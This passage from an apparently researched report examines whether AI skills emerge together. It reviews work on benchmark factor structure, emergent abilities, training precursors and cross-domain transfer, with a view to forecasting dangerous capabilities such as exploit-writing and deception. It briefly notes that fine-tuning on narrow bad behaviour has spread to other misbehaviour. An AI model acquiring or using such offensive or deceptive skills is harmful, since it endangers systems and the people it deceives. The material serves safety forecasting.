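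The factors also fitted newer models less well. Maimon and colleagues built them from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error was between 0.32 and 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the earlier models. Some increase was inevitable because the earlier models had helped to define the factors. They conclude that the structure is largely stable and that a few models account for most of the error. But the newest models matter most to a forecaster. The reconstruction also used those models' own scores, which made it easier than forecasting them.

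### Links between benchmarks, or quirks of each one?

Even if a model has strengths beyond its general ability, each may be confined to a single benchmark. Those strengths would then not help predict its other skills, and a relatedness network would have no links.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction following, and two kinds of reasoning. The misfit column below measures how badly each structure reproduces the correlations between questions. The accuracy column uses Zhou and colleagues' measure on data held out from the fitting. A score of 0.5 on that measure is no better than guessing.

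| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Held-out accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General ability acting through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

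Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, which combines a general ability with a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark. It beats a general ability alone on both measures, so models do have particular strengths. But this structure is of little use for a relatedness network because, under it, knowing that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general ability doesn't help predict whether it is also unusually good at following instructions.

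The last structure lets the particular strengths correlate, as they would have to in a network. It reproduced the correlations slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, which suggests that it was fitting noise. Someone who thinks skills form groups could reply that the six benchmarks were chosen to cover different abilities, so few of them would group together. Hardy and colleagues also found that every structure they tried underestimated how strongly questions in different benchmarks are related, so there are probably some links that the structures missed.

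The links that the general factor doesn't explain may not follow the benchmark labels. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so the true labels explain only part of these links.

One link they did find is negative. Training models to follow instructions raised the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark and tended, much less consistently, to lower the one specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. A network with only positive links would leave out trade-offs like this.

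However, the calculation that removes a general factor can itself produce negative correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the general factor from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The paper interprets this as a sign of hidden groups, with difficult mathematics and science questions in one and programming and simpler arithmetic in another. But with five tests, the calculation alone tends to produce an average of −0.25, and 19 models are too few to tell whether the three positive correlations are meaningful.

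### A capabilities index with four axes

A four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model four ability scores instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability, so a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. Each axis was named based on the benchmarks that reflect it most purely.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles |
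| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions, advanced mathematics, WMDP Biology and Chemistry |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance work tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests that most models now pass |

When the table's builders hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, four axes did far better than one. This is some of the strongest evidence for groups of skills, but it has two weaknesses. First, the table includes groups of people as well as models. People find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single axis was bound to fit the table poorly. Second, the builders hid individual scores, so later models' scores could help predict those of earlier models.

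The axes were hard to pin down too. Only 6% of the table had scores in it, and separate runs of the same calculation settled on two different sets of axes. They agreed only after the builders added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Both assumptions are plausible, but they mean that the scores alone did not determine the groups. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed even with both assumptions in place. (Epoch AI has also described a second component in its own data, nicknamed "Claudiness".)

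### How much the groups could add to a forecast

Zhu's result is the clearest measure of the effect's size. The extra factors added only about four percentage points to what an average of other benchmarks already explained. The general factor matters far more than these extra factors, much as diversification mattered far more than relatedness in trade. A forecaster should therefore start with general ability and treat groups of skills as a possible refinement.

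Skill groups could matter most when two models have the same overall strength or two dangerous skills look equally difficult, because an average can't show which to test first. The four points measured across 96 mixed configurations may understate what the groups add in such cases. But none of these studies checked whether the groups help to choose between models of equal strength.

A larger problem is that the data barely cover the dangerous skills. None of the batteries described here is known to include a dedicated test of cyber offence or deception. Kearns's data include a puzzle set called "Web of lies", but it is a logic test in which the model works out who is telling the truth. Autonomous work is better covered, by Terminal-Bench and the other economic benchmarks in Zhu's data and by the agentic axis of the four-axis index.

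The four-axis index also includes the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, which measure hazardous knowledge. They fall on the same axis as ordinary science questions and advanced mathematics, so a developer could take progress in science as a warning about hazardous knowledge. But the safetywashing study found that general capability already tracked that knowledge closely.

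## The view that new abilities arrive in jumps

A general ability and a group of related skills are both patterns in scores that models already have, so neither can include a skill that no model has yet. For example, if every model scores zero on a test of exploits, the proximity of exploits to every other skill is zero, and the density formula divides zero by zero. Economists don't have this problem, because their tables list only products that some country already exports.

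A forecaster can still hope for early signs, such as a few weak successes before the skill becomes useful. Whether these signs occur depends on how skills first appear.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On short sums, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero through several tenfold increases in training compute, then did far better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion, so the same ability can appear at different sizes in different model families.

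In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later did better than guessing with 540 billion parameters. Anyone who had extended the GPT-3 trend would have forecast no progress.

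Several abilities also seemed to arrive together. Wei and colleagues list three that GPT-3 gained at 175 billion parameters: adding four- and five-digit numbers, answering the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, and understanding directions on a grid. The next-largest GPT-3 model had only 13 billion parameters, so abilities that appeared at different sizes between the two would still look as if they had emerged together.

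### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has several steps, a model has the same chance of success at each, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, then

success on the task = (success on each step)^(number of steps)

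| Success on each step | Task of 5 steps | Task of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |

The model improves steadily at the individual steps, but its score on the five-step task jumps from almost zero to a clear pass. Its score on the longer task jumps later. A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with a true success rate of 3% has about an even chance of failing all 20 attempts, so evaluators could easily record the ability as absent.

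Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. Accuracy on the longer sums jumped when they counted only fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also looked at jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under just two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a multiple-choice answer either full marks or none.

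Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump even when they don't require several steps. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 45% to 55%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. For LaMDA, jumps of this kind disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned increasing probability to the correct answers while their scores were still near chance. But the researchers couldn't predict from this hidden progress when the scores would rise. That would require knowing how much progress a model needs to pass a task.

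Changing the scoring method also doesn't make a dangerous ability arrive more gradually. An attack that gets four of its five steps right still fails. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. A developer can use partial scores for earlier warning, but should still expect the harm to depend on whether the whole attack succeeds.

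### Related jumps

Performance on two tasks that share steps can jump together. Suppose that long coding tasks and exploits each have five steps and share four of them, such as reading code and fixing errors. The model succeeds 90% of the time at each task's remaining step. Persuasion uses five different steps, and the model's success rate stays at 50% on each of them.

| Success on each shared step | Long coding tasks | Exploits | Persuasion |
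|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| 80% | 37% | 37% | 3% |
| 95% | 73% | 73% | 3% |

Abilities can therefore be related and still arrive abruptly. A network built from pass/fail results couldn't show the link between coding and exploits until some model had passed both, but tests of the separate steps might show it earlier. In the Firefox case, a developer might have looked for steady progress on parts of an attack before Mythos Preview could complete a whole one.

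The steps that the two tasks don't share matter too. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time at the step that only exploits require, its success rate on exploits is 8% when its success rate on coding is 73%. One weak step can keep success on the whole task low, much as one missing input can limit production in Hidalgo and Stojkoski's model of trade. A forecaster who knew only that the two tasks share most of their steps would wrongly expect the model to become capable of both at the same time.

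Real steps aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Later studies found that some jumps remain under smoother measures. The 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It reports that on MMLU and a second set of exam questions, accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold. It therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Snell and colleagues also saw a jump in the probability of the right answer on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

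A model's design can also impose a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing how the task is scored wouldn't remove that limit, though the task is artificial.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each from a different random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it at very different points in training. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes,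 and larger models learned the task sooner on average.

In the run that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Over the same interval, the model learned which earlier words to use when making its prediction. The parts of a model that select these words are called attention heads. Copying the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. The jump therefore came from a change inside the model, not from the way its answers were scored.

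This makes it harder to forecast abilities from a model's size and training data alone, because runs with the same size and data gained the ability at different times or not at all. But the tasks were tiny, each based on a single example, and chance mattered less as the models grew. Chance may matter mostly for abilities near the limit of what a model of a given size can learn.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a reason why such an edge exists. In their simplified setting, a model with limited room keeps the features that do most to reduce its overall error. A feature's value for this purpose is

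utility = how often its task appears × how much the feature matters to the task

Small models learn a little of a rare task each time it appears in training, then lose it as common tasks overwrite it. Larger models have room for both. The researchers tested this by inserting new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the rare, complex tasks. If this account is right, two unrelated skills could emerge at the same model size because their features are similarly useful, just as two equally difficult skills would under the one-ability view. A developer who knew how often the training data called for each skill would have some evidence, not available from benchmark scores, about whether the skills will emerge together.

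By 2026, the debate had largely shifted from whether any jumps are real to how many are, and whether anyone can forecast them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents their suddenness as contested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under pass/fail scoring but rises smoothly under a finer measure. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that question as long as the finer measure is available before the jump.

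The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that particular capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In its example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This kind of jump can happen without a new model, when someone finds a better way to use an existing one. But Wei and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting began to beat ordinary prompting only at a model size of about 100 billion parameters.

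### Theories that connect skills through texts

Arora and Goyal (2023) try to explain why many skills arrive at about the same time. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, they imagine a network with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other, where a link means that understanding the text requires the skill. For instance, a news story about a protest might require working out what "they" refers to, understanding "because" and knowing what a permit is.

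Their theory rests on three main assumptions:

- Each text requires a random selection of skills.
- A model's mistakes on simple questions about the texts closely follow its excess loss, which is the part of its prediction error that a perfect model would avoid.
- Excess loss falls as models grow in the way earlier experiments found, by roughly half for each tenfold increase in model size and data.

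From these, Arora and Goyal derive how quickly models learn to combine skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a model ten times larger makes mistakes on 5%. If we join the larger model's texts in random pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake. Each pair of texts requires pairs of skills where a single text required single skills. The larger model is therefore at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase in size gives the same guarantee for groups of four.

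With 10,000 basic skills there are more than 400 trillion groups of four, so most can't have appeared in a model's training data. Arora and Goyal's theory allows a model to become competent at combinations it wasn't directly trained on. They call this slow emergence, because competence improves gradually as models grow.

Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, use a similar network but get a sudden jump, because they make a stricter assumption about learning. In their simplest version, a learner can pick up a new skill from a text only if it already has all the other skills the text requires. Each skill it learns makes more texts useful, which can start a cascade. If c is the average number of skills per text and R is the number of training texts per skill, the fraction of skills learned, ζ, satisfies

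ζ = 1 − exp(−cR × e^(−c(1−ζ)))

Here cR is the average number of texts that use a given skill, and e^(−c(1−ζ)) is the chance that such a text contains no other unknown skill. For texts with an average of five skills, the equation gives these results.

| Training texts per skill | Skills learned | New texts understood |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11% | 1% |
| 2.4 | 18% | 2% |
| 2.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

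About 4% more training text takes the learner from a few skills to almost all of them. Liao and colleagues also consider separate classes of skills, such as mathematics and law. If some texts require skills from several classes, the thresholds coincide and the classes emerge together. A specialised skill that depends on basic ones emerges only after two thresholds, one for the basic skills and one for the specialised texts.

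Nayak and Varshney (2024) apply the same idea to combinations of skills in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*. In their theory, a model can combine two skills if it has the prerequisites for both and has seen them together often enough. They also assume that a model able to combine A with B and B with C can combine A with C. The model can then combine any two skills joined by a chain of such links.

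Random networks have a well-known threshold for such chains. When skills average half a link each, nearly all connected groups are tiny. When they average two links each, about 80% of skills belong to one giant group, so the model can combine about 63% of all pairs. So a modest increase in training can make most combinations available almost at once. Nayak and Varshney accept that scoring can create apparent jumps, but think the ability to combine skills really does cross a threshold.

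These results are mostly about hypothetical networks. Liao and colleagues compared one of their formulas with 100 simulated networks and found some differences when texts contained few skills. The comparison tests the mathematics, but not whether language models learn this way. Nayak and Varshney's theory reproduces a known rule that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, which is only indirect evidence for its account of jumps. Arora and Goyal predict that more complex texts teach more skills for the same loss, but they knew of no study that had tested this. Similar networks lead to slow emergence in one theory and sudden emergence in another, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions about learning.

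Using these theories in place of a relatedness network raises a further problem. If texts combine skills at random, any two skills appear together only as often as their frequencies would produce by chance, so no pair is especially closely related. The theories can then explain why many skills arrive together, but not why hacking would arrive with coding while deception would not. Arora and Goyal allow for separate subjects, such as science and coding, but say their theory can't predict how fast a model will improve in each.

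### Revealing a coming ability by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast jumps by experiment. They took models that could only guess at a task and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on examples of it. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have, and more examples made it appear in weaker models still. From this shift, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

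They described performance as flat until the pre-training loss L falls to a threshold E, and as rising in a straight line after that:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

They estimated the constants from fine-tuned models, then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. They did this with saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

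| Test | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times ahead |

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, these forecasts would give 5 to 11 months' notice. Snell and colleagues note that, for abilities that have already begun to appear, OpenAI had forecast performance at 1,000 times the compute.

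The method could also forecast co-emergence. A developer would estimate the thresholds for two skills separately and check whether they are close together, without needing a relatedness network. But the four tests are much simpler than hacking or autonomous work, and the researchers warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about tasks that combine many skills. They applied the method to a hard programming benchmark that all the Llama 2 models failed, and estimated that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, but the series had no model of that size to test the forecast. Like *Skill-it!*, the method would require training models in the dangerous skill itself.

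### Watching for a precursor during training

A different kind of forecast uses what happens inside a model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, varying only their random starting points. The ability to be forecast was induction, noticing that a sequence has occurred before and predicting that it will continue in the same way. Earlier research had shown that induction builds on an attention head that forms earlier and looks at the previous word.

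Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, depending on the run. The runs developed induction in almost the same order as they formed the precursor, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training needed for induction to appear. An ability's timing can therefore be predictable within a run even if it varies at random between runs.

The length of the warning matters as much as the correlation. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps because it was detecting the jump as it happened.

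Howe then set the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new runs. Induction appeared within the predicted 300-step range in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different language. But the fixed warning time failed when the training settings changed. Halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) or the amount of data per step more than doubled the gap between the precursor and induction. A proportional rule worked better. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor did, and a range based on this ratio was right for all five runs in another blind test.

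The precursor could also form without induction following. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason, and trained ten models on a version that gave them no chance to learn induction. The precursor formed in all ten, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. There were none when the rule also required an early sign of the behaviour itself at the same time.

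Dangerous skills would be much harder to forecast. Howe studied one ability in very small models, and researchers already knew its precursor. Most of the capabilities that worry safety teams have no known precursor. A large developer also usually trains its newest model only once, so it can't measure how much the timing varies between runs or count false alarms in runs where the ability never develops. To forecast which skills will emerge together, it would need a reliable precursor for each one.

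The warning would also come late. If an ability took three months of training to appear, 15% of that would be about two weeks. A developer might tighten its security in that time, but probably couldn't build a new test.

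## Whether linked skills share an ability or a training plan

Howe's precursor gave false alarms when the training changed, and links between benchmark scores could fail in the same way. Suppose coding and exploit-writing scores have risen together in every model so far. If both skills draw on one underlying ability, a developer that trains its next model harder on coding should expect better exploits too. If the scores rose together only because developers were improving both skills, they will stop doing so once a developer trains for only one.

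The distinction matters most for dangerous skills. Customers pay for coding, but few pay for deception, so developers have less reason to train for it. If linked skills share an ability, the dangerous ones will emerge even if nobody trains for them. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that its skill with exploits emerged this way. If linked skills share only a training plan, a network built from skills that every developer trains for will predict that some dangerous skills emerge earlier than they do.

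### The component that looks like Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns beyond general ability in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had scores at several reasoning settings, Epoch kept the best one. It rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models, and ran a principal component analysis.

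The first component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second is borderline when compared with random data, and the rest are no larger than noise would produce. These are the largest weights in the second component.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
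| OSUniverse | Using a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The analyst first read the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at maths. A colleague said it instead distinguished Claude models from others. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

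The method used to fill in missing scores may have exaggerated this contrast. If the most similar models come from the same developer, the estimated scores will make that developer's models look more alike than they are. Still, the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on at the time.

### A deep world and a contingent one

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

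The difference shows up only when the training plan changes, as in these invented scores for four successive models.

| Model | Trained for | Coding | Exploits in a deep world | Exploits in a contingent world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | Both | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | Coding only | 90 | 90 | 70 |

With only the first three models, scores on coding and exploits correlate perfectly in both worlds, and we could not tell the worlds apart by analyzing the scores.

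AI's history includes examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. Language models trained only to predict web text soon beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if improving one skill improved them all. But this spending isn't conclusive either, since specialised training might also improve skills it wasn't meant for.

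One possible test is to give models a benchmark of something unusual and see whether their scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. The choice of benchmark would also be biased, because benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to get more attention.

### Training on one skill and measuring another

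Experiments can settle more than correlations because researchers change the training plan themselves. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeed. The researchers then check whether skills outside the training tasks have changed.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six fields at a time. Scores in maths, coding and science rose even when the training problems came from another field. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output did not rise much unless the models trained on those same tasks.

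The researchers suspect that the models had already been trained on a great deal of maths, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning would help them use what they had learned. Earlier experiments had even raised maths scores with random rewards. A rise in maths scores after training on code is therefore weak evidence that the two skills share an ability.

The choice of training problems also changed the links. Training on harder maths problems instead of a broad mix raised the score on a maths competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

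*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer. The researchers compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere, although some models gained or lost more than 20 points. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in maths, one in coding and one in knowledge-heavy subjects. None of the three improved significantly overall outside its own field. Maths training helped with coding, but neither maths nor coding training helped with law, finance and medicine.

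Even the direction of the effect depended on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues gave a small Llama model the same kind of maths training, its scores in other fields rose by 1.4 points, whereas the original model's scores had fallen by 1.8.

Other experiments conflict on particular links. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training improves puzzle-solving but often makes coding worse. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), maths training barely helped with coding and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that linked skills share an ability. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the models did poorly at the games.

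Some of the apparent losses may reflect how models format their answers rather than a loss of ability. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, one model trained on code formatted its answers to other tasks so inconsistently that the graders had trouble extracting them.

The results for agents, which act over many steps, are similar. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five simulated settings and tested them in all five. In the training setting, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 51 points on average, and one with 7 billion gained 41. In the other settings, both models gained only a little over 3 points on average.

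Two of the settings were an online shop and a grid world called BabyAI. Training the larger model in the shop raised its BabyAI score from 67 to 79, but training it in BabyAI cut its shop score from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list. Proximity is symmetric, so it could not represent a pair of skills where training one helps the other but the reverse does harm.

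A developer can't reliably guess the links from how similar two tasks look, either. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained each model in one of four settings. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared a model for simulated laboratory work better than training on a household simulation did, even though the household tasks look more like laboratory work. Training tended to transfer better from settings that gave the model more information to sort through or needed more planning. Four settings are too few to establish that pattern, but transfer also improved when the researchers added irrelevant details to the training tasks.

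These results don't fit the pure form of either of Epoch AI's worlds. Training on one skill would not make another worse in a deep world, or better in a contingent one. For most pairs, transfer was small compared with the gains on the training tasks, and sometimes it was negative.

These experiments changed only the last stage of training, and any ability that skills share may come mostly from the earlier stage, when a model learns from a vast range of text. But the last stage may be growing in importance. Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains are now coming from more computing power for reinforcement learning, which is part of that stage. If they are right, links that come from the earlier stage could weaken as developers choose different tasks for the later one.

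### Transfer in larger agents

The best recent evidence for shared ability comes from much larger models doing realistic work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving activities such as web browsing and working with spreadsheets and calendars. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. The model also became more careful, running a formal test of its work in 73.3% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%.

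Before the reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model at the office tasks, so some of the improvement may come from copying that model's habits. The researchers ran the training only once and don't claim that the gains are statistically significant.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, applied only reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, using 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. The largest gain was on projects that take hours and had no counterpart in the training, though the model only went from completing one of 20 projects to completing five.

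On one benchmark, most of the original model's failures were near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After training, the model was better at meeting every requirement and at checking its own work. For example, when it had to write a program to decompress files but had no compressed files to test it on, it wrote a compressor first. The researchers conclude that "a way of finishing work" transferred, rather than knowledge of particular subjects.

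Careful finishing helps with most long tasks, including dangerous ones, so this could be a real link between coding and autonomous work. But all six benchmarks test coding or command-line work, so we can't tell from them whether the habit would help with something like persuasion. The researchers behind both experiments work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and benefits if they prove useful.

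### Training on parts and on whole tasks

A long attack combines many simpler skills, so a forecaster needs to know whether a model that learns those skills will also learn to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on stored data, such as inserting an item into a list. They trained one copy of a small model on single operations and another on sequences in which each operation starts from the previous result. They then tested both copies on both kinds of task, with problems up to three times as long as any in the training.

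Training one copy of the model on single operations improved its performance on those operations but did little for sequences, while training another copy on sequences improved both. The gap between the copies was widest on tasks that required working out several partial results and combining them later. Both copies did the single steps almost perfectly, but as the whole tasks got longer, the score of the copy trained only on single steps soon fell to nearly zero.

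He and colleagues explain this with a limit on how often a model can fail:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single steps

C is large if the whole task creates situations that rarely come up when the model practises single steps. In the best case, C equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1% error rate on single steps has at most a 20% chance of failing a 20-step task. If C is 100, the same error rate no longer guarantees any limit on the chance of failure. When a task requires the model to keep track of several branches at once, practice on single steps may never cover the situations that matter. The model could then make no errors on single steps and still fail the whole task.

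A safety team that tested a model only on the separate steps of an attack could therefore expect the whole attack too soon. Success at a whole task is better evidence that a model can do the steps than the reverse. A change in training could also make skills improve together. If a developer switched from short exercises to complete projects, a model might get better at several kinds of long task at once because it had learned to connect steps it could already do. However, training on sequences of steps gave only modest gains on tasks that needed skills missing from the training.

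The researchers found the same asymmetry in a small trial in which models had to call several software tools, but they have not tested for it in anything as complex as hacking.

### Forecasting from what goes into training

If training plans largely determine which skills rise together, a forecaster could study the plans instead of the scores. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that we should judge how hard a task is for AI by the available training data, the cost of telling a model whether it has succeeded, and the resources the human brain needs for the task. The contingent view adds developers' priorities, because developers may decide that a skill isn't worth paying for even if it is easy to train.

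Erdil objects in particular to the assumption that AI will next learn tasks close to those it can already do. Density relies on the same assumption. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, and they expected progress on tasks that programmers could write rules for. Neural networks then learned many tasks that nobody could write rules for. Economists later described AI as cheap prediction, just before models began to write and draw. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and reading comprehension.

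These are good examples of extrapolation going wrong, but Erdil picked them with hindsight and did not compare the two methods on a held-out set of skills. He also accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that models can already do a little. This suggests that a forecaster can use training inputs for a skill that no model has yet, and rely more on scores once models begin to succeed.

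Training inputs offer some basis for predicting which dangerous skills will emerge first. An exploit either works or doesn't, so a computer can grade thousands of attempts, and companies want the skill for finding weaknesses in their own systems. It is harder to grade whether a model has deceived an expert, and there is little demand for a model that can. Developers should therefore see strong exploits before strong deception, even if the two were equally related to coding. But deception could also improve as a by-product of skills that developers do train, such as understanding what other people know. The forecast would then fail, so forecasters still need evidence about transfer between skills.

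Outsiders also know much less than developers about what goes into training. They can follow which training tasks developers buy, a market that Kourabi and Patel cover, but a regulator would probably have to ask developers for the rest.

Developers could measure transfer to dangerous skills without training a model in any of them. A developer could save a copy of a model before a round of coding training, then test the saved copy and the trained model on exploits and deception. If the trained model were better at exploits but not at deception, that would be much better evidence of a link between coding and exploits than a correlation across released models. The developer should also test propensities, because fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has sometimes made models behave badly in other ways.

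## Cyber offence and autonomous work

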